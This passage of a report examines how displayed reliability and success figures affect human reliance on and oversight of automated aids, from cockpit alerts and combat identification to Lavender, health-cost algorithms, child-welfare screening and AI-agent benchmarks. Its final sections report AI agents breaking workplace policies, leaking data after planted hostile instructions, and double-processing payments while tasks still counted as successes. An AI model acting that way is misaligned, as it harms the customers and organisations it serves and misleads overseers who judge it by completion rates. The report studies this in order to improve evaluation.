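This makes sense if controllers can see a conflict developing on the radar screen, because they don't have to guess from the alert's past record whether it is real. But when the aircraft's paths made a conflict hard to visualise, controllers depended more on the system to warn them, yet complied less with its alerts. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the alerts needed no major changes, apart from possible improvements for these harder cases.

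The evidence for that conclusion is useful but limited. The conference version of the study covers five facilities, a small number for comparing false-alert rates. Facilities also differ in traffic and staff, which could hide a modest cry-wolf effect.

False alerts can be far more common than this. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 short-term conflict alerts from a West African control system over 11 months. Experts classified 313 of them as false. Under the threshold model, acting on such an alert without checking would make sense only if missing a real one were about 157 times as bad as responding needlessly. Looking at the radar is much less disruptive than moving an aircraft, so checking could be worthwhile even when so few alerts are real. But controllers may stop checking, or start to disregard other, more accurate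 alarms that have the same sound.

### NASA's flight planner

A low probability of success can also lead people to doubt a recommendation that is still the best one available. NASA's emergency landing planner recommends an airport when an aircraft can't reach its destination. *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* (Ho, Koltai and Johnson, 2014) describes an earlier simulator test in which many pilots preferred long runways even when shorter ones had better weather. Those who chose a worse airport for its long runway tended to crash. This suggested that pilots might choose better if they could see the risk of each option.

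In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues tested a later version of the planner. Twelve airline pilots played ground controllers who had to find airports for six aircraft in each of six scenarios. In some scenarios, they saw only a recommended airport and basic information about it. In others, they also saw a probability of success, with or without the planner's reasons. The best option had an 80–100% chance of success for half of the aircraft and a 40–65% chance for the rest.

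| What pilots did | No probability shown | Probability shown, low-risk aircraft | Probability shown, high-risk aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked the weather report or landing charts behind the recommendation | 61–65% | 28–34% | 41–44% |
| Looked at other airports | 73–74% | 37–38% | 76–78% |

Seeing the probability made pilots less likely to check the planner's information. It also helped them decide where to spend their time, and they looked for alternatives about twice as often when the displayed risk was high. Adding the planner's reasons made little difference to either behaviour, although pilots reported the most trust when they saw those reasons.

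The paper's abstract reports that pilots agreed with the planner more when they had more information, but this effect was not statistically significant (p > 0.10). Agreement did depend on risk, with pilots following 79–95% of recommendations for low-risk aircraft and 73–86% for high-risk ones.

Those extra overrides are hard to justify from the percentage alone. A 55% chance of success meant a 55% chance of landing on the first attempt instead of having to go around, not a 55% chance that the recommendation was right. The planner had always picked the airport with the best estimated chance, so any override sent the aircraft to one it rated lower. Sadler and colleagues suggest that pilots believed the risk estimate but doubted that the planner had found the best option.

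The pilots may have had good reasons. For example, some said they considered whether an airport had services for their airline. The experiment included no deliberately bad recommendations, so it can't show whether the reduced checking would have let errors through.

### Newer AI aids

Researchers have also recently questioned whether pilots should have to judge an AI's recommendation in the middle of an emergency. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compared recommendations with continuous support, which helps pilots keep track of relevant information throughout a flight. The 32 professional pilots in the study decided on diversions faster when they had both. Continuous support could make a reliability figure less important, because pilots who already understand the situation can judge the recommendation for themselves.

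Knowing that an automated system performs well may not be enough to make pilots comfortable with it. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) describes real flights with an autonomous system that consistently gave a smoother ride and followed the flight path more precisely than the test pilot. The crew's trust in the system slowly rose. But during tests that involved deliberately pitching the aircraft up and down, the pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the system was, even though they knew it had finer control. The case study suggests that the difference came from the physical stress of the manoeuvres and the feeling of being in control, neither of which an accuracy figure would change.

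### What simulators can show about rare failures

Simulators let researchers give pilots dangerously wrong advice without putting anyone at risk. The researchers also know where the simulated ice is, so they can tell whether each override was right. This makes simulators well suited to comparing displays, as in the two icing experiments.

Simulator experiments are poorly suited to measuring how pilots respond to an aid that almost never fails. If an aid failed once in 10,000 approaches, the 840 approaches that pilots flew in McGuirl and Sarter's experiment would have had only an 8% chance of including a failure. Researchers therefore have to make failures far more common than they would be in real flights. A pilot who has seen several wrong diagnoses in an afternoon will probably be more suspicious of the aid than one who has seen none in ten years.

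One solution is to let the aid work perfectly for a long time and then make it fail once. But each pilot then provides only one useful observation, because she will expect another failure after the first. If 15 of 30 pilots caught the error, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 69%. Even a full day without failures is a poor substitute for years of routine flying.

Rare failures create a problem for confidence displays too. Suppose confidence drops before 90% of failures, but also on 1% of the approaches where the aid is right. With one failure in 10,000 approaches, the aid would still be right more than 99% of the time when its confidence was low. A failure would be about 90 times more likely after a drop than on an average approach, but pilots would see many harmless drops before they saw one that mattered. Researchers would have to follow pilots for years in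 ordinary service to find out whether they still paid attention by then.

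## How do soldiers and military analysts respond to reliability information?

An aid that identifies enemies will often fail because enemies try to hide from it, whereas a cockpit aid may almost never fail. Telling people how reliable such an aid is seems to help them rely on it to the right degree, at least in simulations. A general statement that the aid has been thoroughly tested changes their decisions only slightly. Most participants in these experiments were civilians.

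Armies already use AI to help choose targets. In the 2026 war against Iran, US commanders reportedly used a system called Maven to get information in minutes that had once taken hours or days, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) note in *What is Human in Judgment?*

### When people see the errors

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) ran three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked at slides of the terrain around Fort Sill, an army base, and judged whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave them its answer.

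The students at first expected the aid to be reliable. After watching it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Those who learned why it might make mistakes trusted it more and relied on it more, whether or not this was warranted.

Explaining why an aid makes mistakes can make an error look less alarming. A student who sees the aid flag an empty hillside may decide that it doesn't work. If she knows what confuses it, she can attribute the mistake to that hillside and keep using the aid elsewhere. But she still doesn't know how many such mistakes to expect, so she could excuse a bad aid as easily as a good one. With an accuracy figure, she could at least have compared the stated accuracy with what she saw.

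### Friend or "unknown"

Combat identification systems are meant to prevent friendly fire. In one design, a soldier aims a device on her rifle at someone, and the device signals a transponder on that person's helmet. If the transponder responds, the person is a friend. If not, the device shows "unknown", and the person could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed.

The soldier needs to know how often "unknown" means an enemy. Leaving civilians aside, if shooting a friend is ten times as bad as failing to shoot an enemy, she should fire only if the odds that the person is an enemy are better than 10 to 1.

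| Share of "unknown" people who are enemies | Odds before she looks | Evidence she needs from her own view |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 2 to 1 | At least 5 times as likely from an enemy as from a friend |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | At least 2.5 times as likely |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | None, unless the person looks like a friend |

In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether people adjust their reliance on an automated aid to match its reliability. The participants, 24 civilians, decided whether to shoot at figures in a computer simulation, with help from an aid whose reliability varied. Half were told how reliable it was. The researchers estimated how much evidence each person required before shooting, which signal detection theory calls response bias. People who were told the aid's reliability adjusted their response bias to it more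 appropriately than those who had to work it out.

Participants' trust in the aid correlated with how much they relied on it, but their beliefs about its reliability did not. This is only weak evidence against the idea that a displayed figure works by correcting people's beliefs, because with 24 participants even a correlation of 0.4 would barely reach statistical significance.

*Beyond Identity* (Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, 2011) compared displays that showed an aid's reliability as a pie chart or as a "random mesh", a patchwork whose mix of colours showed the proportions. Some displays combined the person's identity and the aid's reliability in one symbol, and others showed them separately. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately with the combined symbol. They were also better at telling friends from enemies with the mesh than with the pie chart, although in a second experiment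 this held only when the aid was less reliable. These participants weren't soldiers either. Every display included reliability, so the study compared ways of showing the figure but didn't test whether to show it.

*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* describes a rare test with soldiers and live ammunition. Twelve military police fired M16 rifles at friendly and enemy targets while wearing goggles that dimmed their view by different amounts. A combat identification aid on the rifle was right either 100% or 60% of the time. Both the goggles and the aid's reliability affected the soldiers' performance. The experiment did not compare soldiers who knew the aid's reliability figure with soldiers who didn't.

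### Why reliable advice can be harder to reject

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) asked 18 participants, also civilians, to match enemy targets with friendly units that could attack them. An automated aid sometimes only organised the information and sometimes recommended a choice. It was right either 60% or 80% of the time.

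When the automation was right 80% of the time, its mistakes reduced accuracy more if it recommended a choice than if it only organised the information. At 60%, mistakes substantially reduced accuracy in both cases. Wrong commands also did more harm than wrong status displays in the icing experiment. People may see less reason to check a recommendation that is usually correct.

Kahn and colleagues cite a review with a similar result, in which people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. They call it a paradox that better algorithms make this bias more likely. But a more accurate aid also gives people fewer errors to miss, so fewer can still get through overall. For example, if people catch half the errors of an aid that is right 60% of the time, 20 errors get through in 100 decisions. If they catch only a fifth of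 the errors of an aid that is right 80% of the time, 16 get through.

### "Extensive testing"

The largest experiment on military advice described the adviser's testing in words instead of giving a number. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) surveyed 9,000 members of the public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's and practised on five images with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

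After participants gave most of their answers, an AI or a human analyst recommended an identification, and participants could change their answer. Some participants read that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" for these conditions, while others read that it was "still undergoing testing".

The stronger description raised switching by about 1.7 percentage points when the adviser was an AI. A harder set of images raised it by 3.5 points, and each extra correct answer during practice lowered it by 1.1 points. Overall, people switched 23% of the time when they got advice. That rate includes cases where the advice agreed with their first answer, so it can't be compared with the switch fractions in other experiments.

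The description of the AI's testing made little difference to people with below-average trust in AI. Among people who had identified all five practice aircraft correctly, about 20% switched when the AI was described as well tested and 16% when it was described as still in testing. People who had got all five wrong switched just over 25% of the time under either description. This is reasonable, since someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has little to lose by taking advice, whatever its source.

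Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in people's knowledge of AI, which they measured with an index combining a short quiz, experience with programming and AI applications, and general familiarity. The estimated chance of switching to an AI's answer was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate their competence. On their account, a little knowledge makes people too ready to rely on AI, and more knowledge corrects this.

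The curve alone doesn't show that, because it combines right and wrong advice. Horowitz and Kahn do have some evidence on accuracy. Among people with the least confidence in their own ability, it rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as knowledge of AI increased. There are also few people at the top of the scale, since only 25 of about 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

The response to the description is also hard to judge because the experiment randomized whether each recommendation was right, so the "extensively tested" AI was wrong as often as the one still in testing. It was sensible for people who believed the description to follow the first AI more, but doing so couldn't make them more accurate.

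### Cadets at West Point

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Switched when adviser was "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
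| Switched when adviser was "still undergoing testing" | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Estimated chance of switching to an AI's wrong answer, easier images | 8% | 18% |

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser was well tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. The second and third rows combine human and AI advisers. The paper's summary statistics give overall switching rates about twice as high as the table's, and the paper does not explain the difference, but the cadets' rate is still well below the public's.

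Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain this, since cadets study how to use AI responsibly and expect to depend on it in combat, but they acknowledge that the experiment can't confirm it. The cadets were also much better at the task. The public scored 52% in practice, about what people would get by guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing can't recognise bad advice. The difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice images measure skill only roughly. The public had also answered three years earlier, when AI was less familiar.

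The paper reports that cadets rejected correct advice from the AI in 44% of rounds and the public did so in 45%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to accept good advice.

That conclusion probably rests on counting cadets who already agreed with the AI as having rejected its advice. The cadets would have had about 520 easier rounds with AI advice, and the paper analyses 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. The AI was right in about half of the 516, or 258. The paper counts 229 of those as rejections because the cadet didn't switch. But cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so they probably already had the right answer in most of these rounds. We therefore don't know how much good advice their caution led them to reject.

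Cadets are also not experienced soldiers. *Leading the Convoy* compared 29 members of US special operations forces with 126 undergraduates on a task in which a human adviser and an automated one recommended different routes for a convoy. The two groups made different choices. Military experience is only one possible reason, since the special operations members averaged 38 years old and the undergraduates 19, but the difference is still a reason not to treat students as stand-ins for soldiers.

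### A live estimate of the threat

A soldier can't tell from an overall description of a system's reliability whether the person walking towards her is an enemy. In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) tested a display designed to show this. They recruited 36 active-duty US soldiers and analysed the results of 29.

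In virtual reality, a figure in camouflage walked towards the soldier from 50 or 75 metres away. The soldier had to decide from the camouflage pattern whether the figure was a friend or an enemy, while watching nearby windows for a civilian. A box always surrounded the figure. In two of the three conditions, the display also showed a changing estimate of how likely the figure was to be an enemy, as either a partly filled bar or a row of ten dots. The estimate became more accurate as the figure approached.

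The estimates made little difference to the soldiers' overall error rate, but they seem to have changed which errors soldiers made. Without an estimate, soldiers were cautious about calling someone an enemy, so those calls were more often right than their "friend" calls. With an estimate, this caution disappeared for distant figures. The table shows the results for distant figures with unmixed camouflage patterns.

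| Display | "Enemy" calls that were wrong | "Friend" calls that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Box only | 18% | 38% |
| Box and bar | 39% | 39% |
| Box and ten dots | 33% | 37% |

A wrong "enemy" call means shooting a fellow soldier. If that is much worse than hesitating over an enemy, the soldiers' original caution was justified, and losing it without becoming more accurate left them worse off. Gardony and colleagues interpret the change as greater trust in the system when targets are hard to see. Trusting the system more makes sense for someone with a poor view, but the system's estimate was also least accurate for distant figures.

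The percentages are uncertain, with a plausible range of 20% to 47% for the ten-dot display's 33%. The researchers tested for caution with each display but did not test whether wrong "enemy" calls increased from one display to another. They also added points and other game features to speed up decisions, which took 3.3 seconds on average, compared with 15.7 in their previous study. Soldiers with more time might have kept more of their caution.

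Fighter pilots could soon have to decide whether to take over from an aircraft that flies itself. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) presents a prototype display for a simulated dogfight in which the pilot can take control at any time. One of its cues might read "W30: 75", meaning a 75% chance of winning in the next 30 seconds.

The display gives only the autopilot's chance of winning, but the pilot also needs to know her own. Taylor uses Okamura and Yamada's rule that a person overtrusts a system when she thinks it performs better than she does but it actually performs worse. If the autopilot has a 75% chance of winning, the pilot should take over if her own chance is 85%, but leave the autopilot in control if hers is 60%, however uncomfortable the 75% figure makes her.

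Pilots who tried the prototype found it useful to see whether the aircraft was attacking or defending, a simpler cue than the win estimate. The win estimate was hard to compute, and Taylor concluded that it would be useful only if it was reliable. The presentation includes no data on how often pilots took control.

### Intelligence analysts

Analysts usually have more time than soldiers, and part of their job is to question evidence. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), a study for the US National Intelligence University, tested whether analysts use an AI's advice differently when they can see more of how the AI produced it. The study did not vary a stated accuracy figure.

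In one experiment, 75 imagery analysts began a task that involved counting four-door cars in blurry satellite photographs, and 47 finished. Half were assigned to see a single count from the AI. The others saw counts from six statistical models, with measures of how well each model fitted its data, and could work out which was best. These measures are a kind of performance figure, but they only rank the models, so the best of six poor models would still come first.

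Analysts who saw the six models miscounted by 3.9 cars on average, compared with 6.1 for those who saw a single count. But their counts were no closer to the AI's. Hood had generated the AI's counts at random around the right answer, so analysts could not have improved much by copying them. Perhaps the extra detail made analysts look at the photographs more carefully.

Here too, analysts' own reports were a poor measure of their actual reliance on the AI. Those who saw a single count said they relied on it slightly more, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance, and their answers showed no clear difference.

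In a second experiment, 124 current and former business analysts and editors at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency counted mistakes in written passages. Some could choose between simple and detailed versions of the AI's advice, and about two thirds of those chose the simple one. People with a choice were more accurate when they used the simple version, but having a choice again didn't measurably change how much they relied on the AI. About 89% of those with a choice finished the task, compared with 45% of those without one, so the difference in accuracy may partly reflect who dropped out.

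### Lavender

The most serious reported case of a performance figure affecting human review comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into a system called Lavender. The investigation relied on anonymous testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers.

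According to these officers, Lavender used surveillance data to give most people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as possible targets. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets by hand and found that it was right about 90% of the time. The officers said the army then approved Lavender for wide use and no longer required them to examine the intelligence behind each target.

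If this account is accurate, the 90% was a positive predictive value, because staff had checked people whom the system had already marked. It was therefore more relevant to each decision than the overall accuracy on the radiologist's screen. The sample of 300 names was also large enough that random variation would shift the figure by only about three percentage points in either direction. But the figure would apply only while the army kept the same cutoff score, and one officer said that the number of targets changed constantly with the definition of a Hamas operative.

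The 90% accuracy figure measured only whether the people Lavender marked were affiliated with Hamas, as judged by intelligence staff. It did not depend on whether a man was at the address when a bomb hit it, or on who else was there, so civilian deaths did not lower it. The officers said that the army often attacked men marked by Lavender in their homes, and that in the first weeks of the war it allowed strikes on a single junior militant that were expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians.

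If the 90% figure held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were wrongly marked even by the criterion behind that figure, though the system did not mark all 37,000 for immediate attack. The officers said that the errors included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a name with one. Under the threshold model, approving every name based on the 90% figure alone makes sense only if killing a misidentified person is less than nine times as bad as sparing a militant. The laws of war also impose duties that don't depend on this calculation.

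One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man, since Hamas's armed wing has no women. This check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civil defence worker or a man marked because of his name.

The Israeli military disputed this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant, and that analysts had to verify independently that each target met the requirements of international law and the military's own rules. In a statement to the *Guardian*, it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack.

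The time spent on review is also in dispute. Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote that the early reports of officers having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024. They say the system's use instead reflected how much confidence commanders required under Israel's rules of engagement. The footnote gives no new data on review times, so it doesn't settle whether the officer's figure of 20 seconds was typical, exceptional or wrong.

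The two accounts agree that commanders' decisions mattered. This makes Lavender quite different from the experiments, in which each person saw a figure and decided how much to rely on the advice. According to the officers, the army relaxed its rules for checking because of the 90% figure. An officer who doubted the figure would still have had little time to act on that doubt and no instruction to do so. Kahn and colleagues argue similarly, about military AI in general, that procedures requiring too much trust in a system are a failure of the organisation and not of the individual operator.

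No published comparison shows that the 90% figure caused officers to override Lavender less. The army also wanted many targets quickly, and that pressure could have shortened reviews even without the figure. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to know how often officers rejected names before and after the check, and how many of the rejected names were wrong. The Israeli military has not published those numbers.

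## Which harms do success rates leave out?

Lavender's reported 90% measured whether its targets were affiliated with Hamas, not how many civilians a strike killed. Every success rate depends on a success criterion, the outcome that counts as a success. A figure can be correct by that criterion and still leave out the harm an overseer is there to prevent. The criterion may measure a stand-in for the real goal, treat all errors as equally serious, or ignore side effects. An average can also hide poor results for one group.

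Harms that a success rate leaves out are harder to find than a badly calibrated score. Anyone with enough results can discover that a score is too high, but the same check won't reveal harms that the definition of success excludes.

### When a figure measures a stand-in

Many US hospitals give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex health needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that helps choose those patients. Its developers trained it to predict the cost of each person's care, reasonably assuming that sicker people's care costs more.

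The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median risk score, care cost an average of $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Black patients were therefore sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cutoff for automatic selection, they had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Closing this gap would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

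Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three algorithms of their own on the same kind of data, each to predict something different. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each algorithm.

| What the algorithm predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
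| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three algorithms predicted every outcome reasonably well, and the cost algorithm was the best at predicting cost. A hospital that chose among them by how accurately they predicted cost would have picked the one that selected the fewest Black patients.

Doctors could correct the original algorithm's choices. The hospital asked them to consider each patient above the 55th percentile of risk for enrollment, and gave them details from the patient's records. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%.

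The paper concludes that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. But it reports a p-value of 0.83 for the difference between their choices and random selection, so they may have corrected none of it. Doctors also were not prompted to consider patients below the 55th percentile, however sick those patients were. The study did not test whether reminding doctors that the score predicted cost would have changed their choices.

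Changing what the model predicted worked much better. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. This version reduced the bias by 84%.

### Immediate danger or removal within two years

Child-protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, know that their tool predicts something different from what they are trying to assess. When someone calls the county's hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, a screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. Since 2016, both have seen a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool predicts the chance of safety problems serious enough for a judge to order the child removed from home within two years.

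In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed 13 child welfare workers, who said they mainly judged whether a child was safe now. One supervisor gave the example of a teenager reported for skipping school. The family's long history with public services might raise the risk score, even though the report described no danger.

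Another worker objected that the tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home. Only the agency can remove children, so investigating a family could make removal more likely. A county official explained the workers' resistance differently, saying in 2018 that screeners concentrated on the immediate allegation and needed to learn to trust the score about the child's future.

The official has a point, because a child who is safe today may be in serious danger next year. Some workers agreed that long-term risk mattered but didn't know how to combine it with what they had heard on the phone.

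The choice of target also affects which overrides count as mistakes. Suppose a screener rejects a high score because the child is in no immediate danger, and a judge orders the child's removal 18 months later. The screener was wrong by the tool's criterion, but she may have been right about the immediate danger. A study that scores overrides against the tool's target will therefore leave out the same things as the tool.

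*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) gives a related reason not to equate overriding with distrust. A worker can trust the tool's estimate of one risk and still decide that something else matters more in a particular case.

De-Arteaga and colleagues were able to study overrides because, for some time after its introduction, the tool miscalculated some of the inputs to its scores. Workers therefore sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. During that period, the tool also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The researchers later recalculated what the scores should have been.

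When the screen marked an investigation as mandatory, a screener needed a supervisor's approval to reject it. Workers overrode 34% of these labels by not investigating, and 43% of the labels that were mistaken. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest.

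This is good evidence that experienced workers don't follow a score blindly. They had heard the call and could look up the correct records, and many had done the job before the tool existed. But a "mistake" here meant a score that differed from the one the tool should have produced, so the study can't show whether workers also noticed harms that a correctly calculated score would have left out. The study also examined past records, and the workers saw a risk score, not an accuracy figure.

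### When some failures are much worse than others

A success rate counts a trivial failure and a disaster as one failure each. A hospital or factory choosing between two systems might test each on 1,000 cases.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor failures | 48 | 70 |
| Severe failures | 2 | 0 |
| Success rate | 95% | 93% |
| Total harm, if a severe failure is as bad as 100 minor ones | 248 | 70 |

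System A has a better success rate than System B but does more than three times as much harm. The harm ranking depends on how much worse a severe failure is than a minor one. If a severe failure is as bad as 11 minor ones, the two systems do equal harm. If it is worse than that, B does less harm.

Severity also affects how to judge the person overseeing the system. Someone who catches all 48 of A's minor failures but misses both severe ones catches 96% of the errors but prevents only 19% of the harm. Catching just the two severe failures would prevent 81% of the harm, even though they make up only 4% of the errors. An experiment that counts all errors equally would therefore rank the first person above someone who prevents far more harm.

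People seem to consider severity when they can see a system's mistakes. For *More Than Accuracy* (2020), Heuer and Breiter interviewed 15 students and engineers with a background in machine learning who had used three image classifiers with accuracies of 51%, 65% and 83%. The interviewees considered how bad and how plausible each classifier's mistakes were, as well as how often it was wrong. For example, they thought it was worse to mistake a cat for an aeroplane than for a dog. Heuer and Breiter did not measure whether this affected overrides.

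An error can be plausible and still be seriously harmful. A system may mistake a dangerous skin lesion for a harmless one, or confuse soldiers on opposing sides, because they look much alike. Someone who judges the system by how sensible its errors look could miss the most harmful ones.

### Why a clean record may not show much

Reporting severe failures separately would help, but they may be too rare to count. Suppose a system has no severe failures in 300 trials. If its true rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean record would be

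0.99^300 ≈ 4.9%.

Even if the true rate of severe failures were about 1%, the trials could have produced none, though this would be unlikely. At that rate, 10,000 uses would produce about 100 severe failures. In general, *n* independent trials without a failure rule out only rates above about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

The same calculation weakens the case for System B. No severe failures in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, which is higher than the 0.2% seen in System A. A system with a true rate of 0.2% would have about a 14% chance of showing no severe failures in 1,000 trials. B is still the better choice if severe failures are 100 times as bad, but the test doesn't establish that it is safer.

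A tester would need about 30,000 trials without a severe failure to show that the rate is below one in 10,000. Few overseers will see that many cases, so their own experience can't make up for a figure that leaves out rare, severe failures.

### Averages that hide a weak spot

An overall rate can also hide poor performance for one group of people, as the sepsis model's figure did for older patients, or on one type of work. For example, *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as databases and payment software, on 555 business tasks ranging from travel bookings to customer support.

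Agents built on GPT-4.1 Nano and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning tied for last, each with an overall success rate of 64%. Nemotron's results were fairly even across task types, but GPT-4.1 Nano succeeded on only 32% of the customer-support tasks and 74% of the other tasks. A support manager who relied on GPT-4.1 Nano's overall rate would expect twice as many successes as she got. The agent with the best customer-support results ranked 12th overall.

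An average can also hide unfairness between groups of people, which overrides may reduce or increase. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) found that workers' decisions in Allegheny County had smaller racial disparities than the tool's recommendations. One worker, for example, thought that a prison term from ten years earlier was irrelevant to the present situation. An accuracy figure for the tool would not have shown supervisors that these overrides reduced disparities.

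De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool did not clearly widen or narrow racial disparities. This doesn't contradict GroupLens's result, because De-Arteaga and colleagues compared workers' decisions before and after the tool arrived, while GroupLens compared workers' decisions with the tool's.

### Finished tasks and broken rules

Success rates can also leave out damage that AI agents do while completing a task. In one of Banerjee and colleagues' examples, an agent processed a $15.50 checkout twice. Its reply to the customer was fine, but the customer's loyalty balance was 310 instead of 155. Judging only the reply made the success rate 10.5 to 11 percentage points too high for the four systems they examined this way.

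Some researchers now report a second score that counts only tasks completed without breaking a rule. *HarmonyGuard* (2025) gives simple formulas. Let C be 1 if an agent completes a task and 0 if it doesn't, and let P be 1 if it follows the policy and 0 if it doesn't. Over N tasks,

completion = (sum of C) / N

completion under policy = (sum of C × P) / N.

If an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in 30 of those 80, its completion rate is 80% and its completion under policy is 50%. Completion under policy counts a task only if the agent both completes it and follows the rules. Policy compliance alone is misleading too, because an agent that did nothing would usually comply perfectly.

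*ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) introduced this measure with 375 office-style web tasks. The agents used GPT-4o, a much older model than today's best. They completed 24.3% of tasks but only 15.0% within policy, according to the review *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026). Completion within policy fell from 18.2% to 7.1% as the number of rules rose above five. Some decline is inevitable because each added rule is another one the agent can break. If lapses were independent, an agent that follows each rule 95% of the time would follow all of them on 77% of tasks with five rules and 60% of tasks with ten.

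Later studies show that newer agents have the same problem. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined agents' successes on a well-known customer-service test. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) similarly re-examined 58 runs with perfect scores. In *AgentS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) gave agents office tasks with hostile instructions planted in, for example, a document or web page.

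| Study | Models | Successful tasks with a violation | What counted as a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ST-WebAgentBench* | GPT-4o | 38% | Breaking a workplace policy, such as acting without consent |
| Cao and colleagues | GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking, Mistral-Large-3 | 27–78% | Breaking a policy, misinforming the customer or ignoring a request |
| *Willful Disobedience* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83% | Any breach of the required procedure |
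| Zhou and colleagues | Five, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | A prohibited act, such as leaking data |

These percentages can't be compared directly, and they don't measure how often agents cause harm. The 83% includes many breaches of a minor rule against messaging the user and using a tool in the same step. Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge most of the violations, some of which were false statements to customers rather than harmful actions. Every task in Zhou's study contained an attack, so the 71% is weak evidence about ordinary use.

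Zhou's results show that an overseer can be badly misled by taking task completion as a sign of safety. Agents completed about 94% of the 6,560 runs, but they completed only about 28% of all runs without triggering any of the study's signs of unsafe behaviour. The published figures imply that 71% of the completed runs were unsafe, compared with about 28% of the incomplete ones. One likely reason is that an agent that stops early has less opportunity to do damage.

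Choosing a system by its completion rate can mean choosing a less safe one. In one set of tests in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 completed more tasks than Gemini 3.1 Pro but had notably weaker safety results. Gemini had the best overall score once the researchers took safety into account.

A gap between completion and a stricter score can reflect unfinished work rather than broken rules. In Banerjee's tasks with explicit prohibitions, agents avoided every prohibited action in 91.2% of trials but met all the requirements in only 66.8%. In at least 73% of the failures, therefore, agents took no prohibited action but left part of the task undone. An overseer needs to know which kind of failure is common, because she might let an agent retry an unfinished task but would want to stop it before it deleted someone's files.

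### What users learn from an agent's successes

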